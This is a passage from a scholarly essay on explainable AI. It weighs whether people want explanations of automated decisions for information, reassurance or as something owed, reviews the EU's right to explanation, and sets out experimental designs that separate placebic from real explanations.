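However, the fact that people cannot use an explanation does not show that they want it for comfort. They may still be curious, and the research on "why" questions linked curiosity to how much people expect to learn. People also judge poorly how much they have learned, which explains why a bad explanation can please them afterwards, but not why they wanted an explanation in the first place.

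People may also be wrong about whether they can use an explanation. The participants who thought Shapley scores showed them how to change an outcome presumably valued the scores as information, though the scores lacked the information they needed. A researcher who found that an explanation was useless in practice would have to find out what its readers believed it could do for them before concluding that they valued it for comfort.

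The wish to contest a decision is more of a problem for the argument, which depends on the premise that people who cannot check an explanation cannot act on it. In *The explanation dialogues*, the same experts who criticised the SHAP plot conceded that it would partly help customers to challenge a decision. One said that customers would "know where to further inquire" and could contest the outcome even without understanding the explanation. The applicant does not have to know how SHAP works to see that the bank counted a two-year gap against him. He can send in his degree certificate and ask a person to look again, but he would not know what to dispute if the bank had said only "because the algorithm calculated it".

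People's stated preferences also suggest that they value explanations more for use than for comfort. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) summarises research in which users often preferred explanations that were short, drew a contrast and suggested an action. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which non-experts wanted to ask their own questions and to know whether an explanation was correct. Someone who only wanted reassurance would have little reason to ask about correctness. But people can easily tell a researcher that they care about accuracy, and many would be embarrassed to say that any explanation would satisfy them.

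So the argument from use applies only to people who cannot act on an explanation, do not believe that they can, and are not curious about the model. If they still want an explanation, comfort is a likely motive, although some may want one because they think the bank owes it to them.

### Whether reassurance is a legitimate aim

Reassurance can help people when their unease is mistaken, even if it sounds like a trick. The way people treat human decision-makers gives some reason to suspect that their unease often is mistaken. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) observe that judges, recruiters and doctors routinely decide without explaining how, and they report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from humans than from algorithms. Summarizing this research, Young (2022) attributes the difference to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. Zerilli and colleagues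 similarly suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be.

This double standard could mean that people fear models too much or that they trust human judges and doctors too readily. Whether the fear is misplaced depends on how well the model performs compared with whoever would otherwise decide. Suppose the loan officer is right about 75 of every 100 applications and a model is right about 85, but she ignores it because it makes her uneasy. If an empty sentence under each label calmed her enough to follow the model every time, she would make ten more correct decisions per 100 applications. An ideal reasoner would get nothing from the sentence, because they would not have ignored a good model, but it would help the officer overcome a mistake.

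People can also reasonably take comfort from being offered a reason at all. A developer who is willing to explain a model's decisions may be more careful than one who isn't. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 90 percent of the careful ones give reasons but only 30 percent of the careless ones do. A user who sees that a reason was given can then raise her estimate that the developer is careful from 50 to 75 percent, without reading the reason. She has learned about the developer, but not about how the model reached its decision. This resembles the suggestion that an empty reason at the photocopier worked as a sign of consideration.

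But empty reasons are easy to produce, so careless developers can supply them too once they notice that reasons calm people. If 90 percent of careless developers do so, the user's estimate falls back to 50 percent and the reason is no longer evidence of care. A developer's willingness to explain is better evidence when careless developers would find it hard to imitate, for instance because outsiders can check the explanations against the model and expose false ones.

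The same problem affects the officer's gain of ten correct decisions. "Because the algorithm calculated it" can be said of any model, good or bad, so it would calm her just as well if the model were right about only 60 applications in 100. By following that model, she would make 60 correct decisions instead of the 75 she would make on her own, a loss of 15. If she cannot tell which model she has, the reassurance improves her decisions on average only when more than three in five such models are good. Even then, she would do better with an explanation that calmed her about the good model and alarmed her about the bad one.

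Some evidence suggests that explanations do protect bad models in this way. *Seeing to Think?* notes that they sometimes increase trust when a system's output is wrong or uncertain. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations given as rules or examples often made users rely more on predictions, including incorrect ones. According to *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), even animations that simulate transparency can make people overconfident in a system that errs. These animations reveal nothing about the system, so they are the closest of these cases to the empty sentence.

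Honest explanations do not always reassure people. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) argues that transparency builds confidence in users who have little idea how a system works, but can undermine it in those who already have a theory and then see the system behave differently. A company that only wants calm customers therefore has a reason to avoid detail, since an empty explanation cannot contradict what a customer believes. An applicant who wants reassurance only when it is warranted should prefer an explanation that could have worried him.

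Weller's list of acceptable aims for transparency includes helping society become comfortable with a system's strengths and limitations and overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown. He requires that the explanations be faithful, which an empty sentence cannot be. He adds that faithfulness may not be enough when a company wants to steer people towards an action, such as a purchase, because it can choose whichever of many accurate explanations serves it best. A bank that wanted to avoid complaints could likewise name the employment gap rather than an equally important factor that the applicant would find objectionable.

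Eiband and colleagues are more lenient about empty explanations. They compare deceiving people with such explanations to manipulative interface design, but suggest that the explanations might serve as placeholders for new users until the system has enough data to give a real reason. However, a system that lacks the data to explain its recommendations to a new user may also lack the data to make good ones, so a placeholder could reassure people when they have most reason to be cautious. This risk is small if the system is suggesting dinner.

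## The views that explanations are owed and that a tested record is enough

The informational and reassurance views both judge an explanation by what it does for its reader. A third view is that the bank owes a refused applicant its reasons whether or not they help or comfort him. A fourth is that people should accept a model because tests show that it works, and that explanations add little to the test results. These last two views are about what people ought to get, but they also suggest what people might want. Someone who thinks he is owed a reason may ask for one he can't use, and someone satisfied with test results may not ask at all.

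### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) derives a duty to explain from a general account of rights. On this account, a right protects an interest by limiting what decision-makers may do. The interest must be important, widely shared and under ongoing threat. The limit must be necessary to protect that interest, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable.

The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to present her interests and values to the people who make decisions about her and to adapt her behaviour to their rules. Vredenburgh thinks it matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't easily leave. For example, few people can buy a home without credit, and applicants don't set the lender's rules. Opacity threatens this interest because an applicant who doesn't know that the bank counts employment gaps against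 him can't try to avoid them or point out that he spent his own gap finishing a degree.

Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to two kinds of explanation, both stated in terms of rules. A causal explanation tells the applicant why he was refused, for instance that gaps of more than a year lower the score and his lasted two. A normative explanation tells him why the bank has that rule, perhaps because people with long gaps have defaulted more often. He needs the causal explanation to correct a mistake, and the normative one to argue that the rule is unfair to people who go back to education.

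The argument resembles the informational view, since an applicant can advocate for himself only if the explanation is informative. But on the decision-theoretic account, an explanation has no value to someone whose choices it cannot change, whereas a right to one covers everyone in the applicant's position, including people who will never use it. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, go further and describe explaining as a moral duty, which they think captures more of what is at stake than rights do.

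The most contestable step is Vredenburgh's claim that the burden of a right to explanation is tolerable. Suppose a bank could give reliable explanations only by replacing an opaque model that classifies 85 of every 100 applicants correctly with a simple one that classifies 82 correctly. Three more applicants in every 100 would get the wrong decision so that all 100 could have reasons. The claim would be harder to defend if the gap were ten people, or if the model were diagnosing cancer.

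The duty to explain may also apply to human decisions. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis" that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand. Under this thesis, a loan officer who refuses an applicant on a hunch would owe the applicant reasons just as much as a bank that uses a model would. The double standard that Bonezzi and colleagues found suggests that people either reject this symmetry or fail to notice how little humans explain.

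### Whether explanations are valuable in themselves

Vredenburgh's right still rests on what explanations enable people to do. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations would be valuable even if they brought about nothing else, such as fairness, trust or accountability, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers three separate arguments for this, based on participation, knowledge and actualisation (the development of a person's capacities).

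The refused loan applicant illustrates the first two. Without reasons, he is subjected to a procedure in which he has no part, and he doesn't know something important about his own life. Both could be bad for him even if no appeal would succeed and he never borrows again.

A sceptic can reply that each argument shows only that explanations are a means to some other good. If explanations matter because they let people participate, then participation is what has value. Colaner could answer that the explanation is part of participating, just as hearing the evidence is part of taking part in a trial. On either view, an applicant can value an explanation for reasons other than a better decision or a calmer mood, which weakens the argument that people who can't use an explanation must want it for comfort.

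### Whether an empty explanation could discharge the duty

"Because the algorithm calculated it" would be an inadequate explanation under any of these arguments. It does not support informed self-advocacy, give the applicant knowledge of the decision, or let him take part in it. If it soothes him, he may be worse off than if the bank had said nothing, because he is less likely to press for the reasons he is owed.

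An empty explanation could fulfill only a much weaker duty, such as a duty to acknowledge people politely. Even that duty doesn't require a placebic explanation, because a bank can politely write "we regret that we cannot lend to you" without pretending to give a reason.

An explanation must also be true. An applicant who is told that an employment gap sank his application, when the model marked him down for his postcode, will waste his appeal on the wrong point. Since he cannot see the model, someone else may have to check the explanation for him. A duty to give faithful, checkable reasons is therefore much harder to meet than a duty to give merely plausible ones. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor argues that the moral motives for wanting explanations determine what counts as an adequate one, and that automated systems may be unable to provide it. She recommends judging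 such systems by their outcomes instead, which is close to the view that a tested record is enough.

People who believe they are owed reasons should behave differently from people who want comfort. They should ask for an explanation even when they have no use for it, and an empty one should annoy them. They may also value the offer of an explanation they never read, as a citizen can value the right to see a file without ever asking for it.

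### What European law requires

European law treats explanations as owed and specifies their content. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind, and CK asked for it.

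The agency replied with a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This looked like a reason but told CK almost nothing about why she had been refused. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, it also appeared to be false, because the information sent to CK suggested that she had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. If she had wanted only comfort, a letter implying that her credit was excellent should have pleased her. Instead she kept litigating, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found against the agency. A wish for comfort is a poor explanation of her behaviour, though one determined litigant doesn't show what most applicants want.

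The Court began with the word "meaningful". In some language versions of the regulation, the equivalent word mainly means useful or relevant, and in others it mainly means important. The English and German words can mean either understandable or of some value. The Court held that these meanings complement one another. It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do so properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

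The Court of Justice derived from this "a genuine right to an explanation". A company has to tell the person, in terms she can follow, what data about her went into the decision and how the system arrived at its result. Its account must cover the method "actually applied", so faithfulness is a legal requirement. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

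CK still has no guarantee that she can check the explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the agency give her its formula, the values it assigned to her and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the accuracy of its account. The Court did not require these disclosures. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

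The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the final decision. The right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

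An empty sentence would probably fail this test too. The Polish newspaper article *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia?* (Dziennik.pl, 2026) gives almost the same example as the one here, and concludes that saying the decision "was based on a statistical model" would not fulfil the purpose of Article 86. This is a journalist's reading, and the courts have not settled the point yet.

The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no exception to the general starting date, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

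However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect, unless the systems' designs change significantly later. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A bank that installed its model in 2025 and never redesigned it might therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the "rules for high-risk AI systems in Annex III" and no separate date for the right to an explanation. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim, at least where the decision is fully automated.

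Neither law is evidence of what most people value. Legislators can require informative explanations because they think citizens should want them, or because they fear that companies would otherwise give reassuring ones.

### Why people accept bad news more readily with reasons

Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how institutions reach decisions, comes closer to people's motives. In *To Justify or Excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) combined 54 independent samples and found that people judged decisions to be fairer, and responded to them better, when they received explanations. These studies mostly concerned human decisions, often at work. The finding is compatible with people learning from the reasons that the decision was correct, taking the explanation as a sign of respect, or simply feeling better because of the reasons.

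In a well-known field study by Greenberg (1990), *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, a manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15 percent in some of its plants. Employee theft rose in those plants, but less where managers had explained the cut thoroughly and sensitively. The employees who stole less had received both more information and more consideration, so the study doesn't distinguish between these accounts.

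Greenberg tested the effects of information and respect separately in a laboratory experiment with 102 students, *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993). He paid some of them $3 for work that should have earned $5, and varied both the quality of the information they received about the underpayment and how much concern the experimenter showed. The students could then take more money than they were due. Underpaid students stole less when they received good information, and also when the experimenter was considerate. Information and respect therefore each seem to matter in their own right. But the experiment measured theft, not how the students felt, and a student who feels respected may also feel comforted, so it doesn't settle whether the third account is right.

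These results do not transfer easily to an AI model. A manager can show concern in person, but a written explanation beneath a "high risk" label can convey respect only through its wording or the effort someone put into making it accurate. If respect accounts for much of the effect, an automated explanation may have less effect than the same words spoken by a loan officer.

Shaw and colleagues also found that excuses worked better than justifications. Someone who gives an excuse denies full responsibility, for instance by blaming a fall in sales, while someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility and defends the decision. Because the two differ in content, people must have paid attention to what they were told. But the finding also suggests how an empty explanation might reassure people. "Because the algorithm calculated it" gives the applicant no information about the decision,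 yet it works as an excuse because it shifts the blame from the bank's staff to a machine. These studies didn't test such a sentence, and an applicant might equally resent a bank for blaming its software.

A similar pattern appears in court cases. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release on ResponseSource, reports research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI reached its decisions raised trust in unfavourable rulings and made people less inclined to appeal. The legal right to an explanation exists largely to help people contest decisions, so fewer appeals are not obviously a success. The explanation saved people a futile appeal if it showed them that their case was weak, but it worked against the law's purpose if it calmed them into giving up a good case.

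### The case for relying on a tested record

Many people take medicines without knowing how they work, and would not usually ask for an explanation if trials had shown the medicine was safe and effective. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors should treat AI models similarly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Opaque decisions are common in medicine even without AI, and experienced doctors can't always say what led them to a diagnosis.

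London mainly argues that medicine knows little about causes. Where such knowledge is incomplete, a plausible explanation can be wrong, and a doctor who insists on one may reject a treatment that works. He therefore thinks that producing good results and verifying them can matter more than being able to explain them. He recommends that regulators confine each model to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable, and he doesn't recommend trusting models in general.

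Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method has achieved what they describe. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying their reliance on a model or avoiding discrimination. In her view, researchers who treat opacity as the problem have assumed one solution and may overlook others.

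The bank can test whether its model discriminates against women by comparing the model's errors for men and women with the same repayment history, without explaining any single decision. Such a test could detect the bias in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, where accurate explanations listed a university but not its connection with gender. Likewise, the loan officer deciding whether to rely on the model can check how often its past predictions came true.

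In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that requiring explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions would make the model redundant. In his view, an explanation helps people only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead. He also points out that much AI does low-risk work for which nobody needs an explanation.

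The dilemma is incomplete, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to write down all the good ones. The loan officer knows that a gap spent finishing a degree should not count against an applicant. She can use this knowledge to notice a mistake by the credit model, even though it wouldn't be enough to build a model with several hundred inputs.

### What a good record can hide

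A test record gives a model's accuracy over many cases but doesn't show whether the present case is an exception. Suppose a model is correct for about 85 percent of applicants overall, and one in twenty applicants has a gap due to study. The model could be correct for only 40 percent of these applicants and about 87 percent of the rest, and its overall accuracy would be the same. An officer who knows that the applicant was studying needs to know whether the gap led to the label, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

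Someone who thinks a tested record is enough can answer that the bank should test the model separately on people with study gaps. This works when someone has thought of the group and the data identify its members. In the loan example, the applicant's studies were mentioned in a private note that the model never received, so the bank could not have tested for them. Circumstances can also combine in far more ways than any bank could test.

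A tested record can mislead even about a group that everyone can identify. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a simpler system trained on the same data had learned a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment and died less often. Sending these patients home because of that pattern could have killed them. The researchers chose not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or similar ones that nobody would see.

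Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with similar patients who don't, but a predictive model is often tested on past data, which reflect how people acted before the model existed. London's comparison with aspirin therefore holds only for models that have been through a comparable trial. Such a trial might have exposed the asthma problem, but perhaps only after patients were harmed, whereas a doctor could spot it by reading a single rule.

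This does not show that explaining individual decisions helps in general. The doctors benefited because they could read the rule and knew why it was dangerous. An officer who overrides the model whenever its reason sounds odd will also reject correct predictions. She improves on the record only if she is right more often than the model in the cases where she objects. London would say that this needs testing too. Herzog (2022) is more optimistic, arguing in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* that explanations support good medical practice, including direct contact between patients and doctors.

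A record has another limitation for the person who receives the decision. An applicant who hears that the model is right 85 percent of the time has learned that 15 in every 100 people get the wrong result, but not whether he is one of them or what he could say to show it. The record also measures whether applicants repay, which is what the bank cares about, but he may object that the bank should not have considered his employment gap at all. Doctors and patients mostly want the same result, so the argument from medicine is weaker where the two sides' interests conflict.

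Krishnan could reply that contesting a decision is another purpose that doesn't require an explanation of the model. The bank could let any refused applicant submit more facts and have an officer decide again from the beginning. This would help many people, but the applicant would have to guess which facts mattered and might not think to mention a degree he finished two years ago.

### When accuracy and interpretability conflict

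Most people want both accuracy and reasons, so researchers have asked them to choose. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 non-experts, who rated how important it was that people could understand an AI system's decisions in a range of real applications. The researchers also varied how much was at stake and whether the system distributed something scarce.

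Participants wanted interpretable AI regardless of how accurate or autonomous the system was. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, but those were also the conditions in which they prioritized accuracy when they had to trade one against the other. That preference fits the view that a tested record matters more, although participants who preferred accuracy still valued interpretability.

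The results differ when people deliberate about particular uses. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but gave explainability equal or greater weight for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

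The jurors wanted explanations mainly for their information, which they thought would help people learn and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct bias. A rejected job applicant can change how she applies next time, but a stroke patient can do little with an account of how the model read his scan. The study had only 36 jurors, too few to give reliable figures for the public, and people who have to defend their votes in front of others may be reluctant to give comfort as a reason.

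*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023), a later survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain, found much less support for putting accuracy first. Ten percent agreed that making the most accurate decision was more important than providing an explanation. Another 31 percent rejected the trade-off and chose the option that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

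The difference probably comes partly from the questions. The survey asked about AI decisions in general, without naming a disease or a number of extra mistakes, whereas Nussberger and colleagues specified the stakes and the jurors considered particular uses. It is easier to insist on an explanation when nobody has said how many wrong diagnoses would result from requiring one. None of the three studies gave participants an explanation or asked them to give up anything of their own for one. They measured what people think AI systems should be like, and someone who supports a right to explanations for everyone may still skip one he is given, just as loan officers sometimes avoid explanations that could draw attention to race or gender.

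## How an experiment can separate information from reassurance

Most experiments on explanations compare people who see a model's output and an explanation with people who see only the output. Any difference between the two groups could come from the information in the explanation or simply from being given a reason.

### Presence and content

A further group can separate these possibilities. Its members see a placebic explanation, such as "because the algorithm calculated it". Let A₀ be the share of outputs that people accept without an explanation, Aₚ the share with a placebic one and Aᵣ the share with a real one. Then

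Aᵣ − A₀ = (Aₚ − A₀) + (Aᵣ − Aₚ)

The total effect of an explanation is the sum of a presence effect and a content effect. The presence effect is what people do differently because they were given a reason at all, and the content effect is what they do differently because of what the reason says. The same sum applies to trust, accuracy or any other outcome. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation in a way that also combines presence and content.

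*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used this design in the experiment on fake hotel reviews described earlier. All three groups saw the model's label. One group also saw highlights on the words with the most weight in the model, and another on random words.

*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such studies, treats the availability of an explanation and its information content as separate variables. It suggests varying the content after a study has shown that explanations are useful in the setting. But explanations could seem useful in that first study merely because they are present, so it is safer to include from the start a group that gets placebic explanations, which carry no real information.

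The split assumes that the placebic text only supplies the form of a reason. If "because the algorithm calculated it" annoys people, they may accept decisions less than they would with no explanation, which would make the content effect look larger than it is.

### Why average acceptance misleads

Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay and is right in 70 percent of cases. Researchers randomly assign loan officers to three groups and record which predictions each officer accepts.

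| | Accept right outputs | Accept wrong outputs | Accept overall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Placebic explanation | 62% | 62% | 62% | 54.8% |
| Real explanation | 78% | 38% | 66% | 73.2% |

Only two predictions are possible, so an officer who rejects a wrong one decides correctly. With the real explanation, officers decide correctly in 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 73.2 percent of cases.

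The content of a reason adds 18.4 points to correct decisions, while its presence adds 4.8. Overall acceptance seems to favour the reassurance view, since presence adds 12 points to it and content only 4, but this measure hides most of the effect of content. The real explanation raises officers' acceptance of right outputs by 16 points and lowers their acceptance of wrong ones by 24. Because 70% of outputs are right and 30% are wrong, these changes largely cancel out in overall acceptance (0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 24 = 4).

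The placebic explanation improves decisions only because the model is right more often than the officers. It makes them accept more of the model's outputs, whether correct or incorrect, which would harm their decisions if the model were usually wrong. Officers who accepted every output would be right 70 percent of the time, as the model is, and only the group with real explanations does better.

Researchers should therefore measure acceptance separately for right and wrong outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, do this with signal detection theory, which turns the two rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of bias. If H is the share of right advice that people follow and F the share of wrong advice, the standard formulas are

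d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a negative c means that they tend to accept advice whatever its quality. In the example, both numbers are zero without an explanation. The placebic explanation leaves d′ at zero and moves c to −0.31, while the real one raises d′ to 1.08, with c at −0.23. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies the same separation to explanations in recommender systems.

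Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree, because someone who already agrees has no need to change their answer to follow the advice. Their measure therefore requires recording each person's own answer before showing them the advice.

### Sample size and equivalence

A difference of 4 points in overall acceptance is hard to detect. For a study to have an 80 percent chance of finding it (its "power") at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs

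n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.04² ≈ 2,250 people

if each person judges one output. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. Asking each person to judge 20 outputs helps less than one might hope, because one person's judgements resemble each other. If they have a correlation of 0.2, each group still needs about 540 people.

The effect is much easier to detect when researchers separate right outputs from wrong ones. Detecting the fall from 62 to 38 percent on wrong outputs takes about 65 people per group. Since 30 percent of outputs are wrong, a study with about 220 people per group would include enough wrong outputs, and enough right ones too. More accurate models make it harder to collect enough wrong outputs. Lai and Tan's model was right 87 percent of the time, so a participant who judged 20 reviews saw only two or three errors.

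Small studies often find no significant difference between real and placebic explanations, but that does not show that the two work equally well. With 500 people per group, acceptance rates of 62 and 66 percent would not differ significantly. The 95 percent confidence interval for the content effect would run from about −2 to +10 points, so the effect could be zero or almost as large as the presence effect. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) found no significant difference in trust between warnings with and without explanations (p = 0.33), and suggests that explanations do not work through trust. That result alone does not rule out an effect that the study was too small to detect.

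To show that two explanations have nearly the same effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, say 4 points, and then check whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference falls entirely between −4 and +4. If it does, they can rule out that either the real or the placebic explanation beats the other by 4 points or more. In the study with 500 people per group, the interval would run from about −1 to +9, so the study would show neither a difference nor equivalence. If the explanations truly had the same effect, researchers would need about 2,500 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence.

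Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used such tests in *Beyond Satisfaction*, a study of 189 people who learned when Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. They treated a difference of half a point on a seven-point rating scale as negligible. The ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not establish either a difference between real and placebic explanations or their equivalence.

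The choice of margin can decide the result. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers. They treated an effect as negligible if it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 0.84 and 1.20. The rise from 62 to 66 percent multiplies the odds by 1.19, so it is negligible by that standard. Berger and colleagues set their margin at one percentage point, so the same rise would count as a real effect. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data and justify it by how much a difference would affect the people concerned.

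### Four further manipulations

Researchers can change where an explanation comes from, what it reveals, when people see it and whether they must pay for it. People who value explanations for their information should respond differently to each change than people who value them for reassurance.

| Change to the explanation | If people want information | If people want reassurance from any reason | If people think they are owed reasons |
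|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from another case | They reject it if they notice the mismatch, and otherwise decide worse | They accept the output as readily as with the right explanation | They object when they find out |
| It reveals a flaw in the model | They reject the output, but still want such explanations | They accept the output as they would with any other reason | They want it as grounds for a complaint |
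| They see it only after their decision is fixed | They want it less, unless they are curious or expect similar cases | They want it as much as before | They want it as much as before |
| They must buy it | They pay for what it adds to their decisions or understanding, and nothing for an empty one | They pay more when they are uneasy, even for an empty one | They may refuse to pay for something they are owed |

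People who think a tested record is enough should react little to any of these changes and more to a report of how often the model has been right.

An explanation taken from another case matches a real one in length, vocabulary and apparent effort, unlike a placebic explanation such as "because the algorithm calculated it". Suppose an officer reads "two-year employment gap" beneath the label of an applicant who has never been out of work. She can see that the reason is wrong if she has the application form. Without it, she may follow the false reason because she wants information, so researchers must check her decisions as well as her acceptance. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline because they are bad in a different way from empty ones. Researchers should therefore use explanations from other cases in addition to the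 placebic group, not in place of it.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), participants judged the fat content of meals with help from a simulated AI that explained itself by showing examples. For one picture, the examples revealed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone who used the explanation's content would reject that recommendation, but this would show only that they had read the explanation, not why they wanted it. If people still chose to see explanations after learning that these could expose mistakes, that would be better evidence that they wanted information, since a person who wanted only comfort would have reason to stop.

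*Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) is a registered plan for an experiment that varies the timing and price of an explanation. Participants predict whether a loan applicant repaid, and can bid for one line that names the main feature behind the model's "high default risk" label. Some buyers see the line before their final prediction, and others see it afterwards, when it can no longer affect their bonus. Chan interprets the bids of people who would see it afterwards as the value of curiosity or "consumption", which could include comfort. Researchers could separate curiosity from comfort by also offering an empty explanation after the decision, because a curious person would have no reason to pay for it.

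The bids use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure. Each person states the most she would pay for the explanation, and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the explanation at that price. Since her bid doesn't affect the price, she gains nothing by misstating what the explanation is worth to her.

Participants bid for the explanation once without private information, and again after reading a note that the applicant's employment gap was due to a training programme. The increase in their bids is meant to measure how much more useful the note makes the explanation. But people might also bid more because the note makes them curious, or because they think the researcher expects a higher second bid. Some participants would see the explanation only after deciding, so usefulness cannot explain any increase in their bids. Subtracting their average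 increase from that of the other participants gives a better estimate of the added usefulness.

Some participants also receive a short guide showing that the note matters only when the gap drove the label. If the guide raises their bids, people who bid low without it may have cared about information but failed to see how they could use the explanation.

### What can spoil the test

A placebic explanation can contain information by accident. In one of Shymanski and colleagues' placebic texts, participants read that the best age to claim a pension "depends on the factors provided", followed by a list of those factors. They learned nothing new because the factors were already on the screen, but a refused loan applicant who read a similar list would learn what data the bank had used. Written explanations can also repeat other evidence. Lukassen and colleagues' explanations described the model's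 SHAP scores and accuracy figures in prose, so the researchers compared readers who had both the text and the figures with readers who had only the figures.

Random highlights can carry information too. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested this for a classifier that labelled tweets as offensive or not. When they gave it only four randomly chosen words from each tweet, its label matched the one it gave the whole tweet 74 percent of the time, against about 50 percent by chance. In one of the ten sets of tweets that participants saw, the figure was 93 percent, close to the 97 percent average for real highlights. Participants could see the whole tweet, so they may have learned little from the random highlights, but some must have fallen on words that mattered to the classifier and so could pass for real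 explanations. When random highlights carry information, the presence effect looks too large and the content effect too small.

Participants may also guess the study's purpose. An officer who reads a detailed reason for one applicant and "because the algorithm calculated it" for the next will notice the contrast, and may reject the second output to show that she was paying attention. Lai and Tan avoided this by showing each participant only one kind of explanation and letting nobody take part twice, though this design needs more participants.

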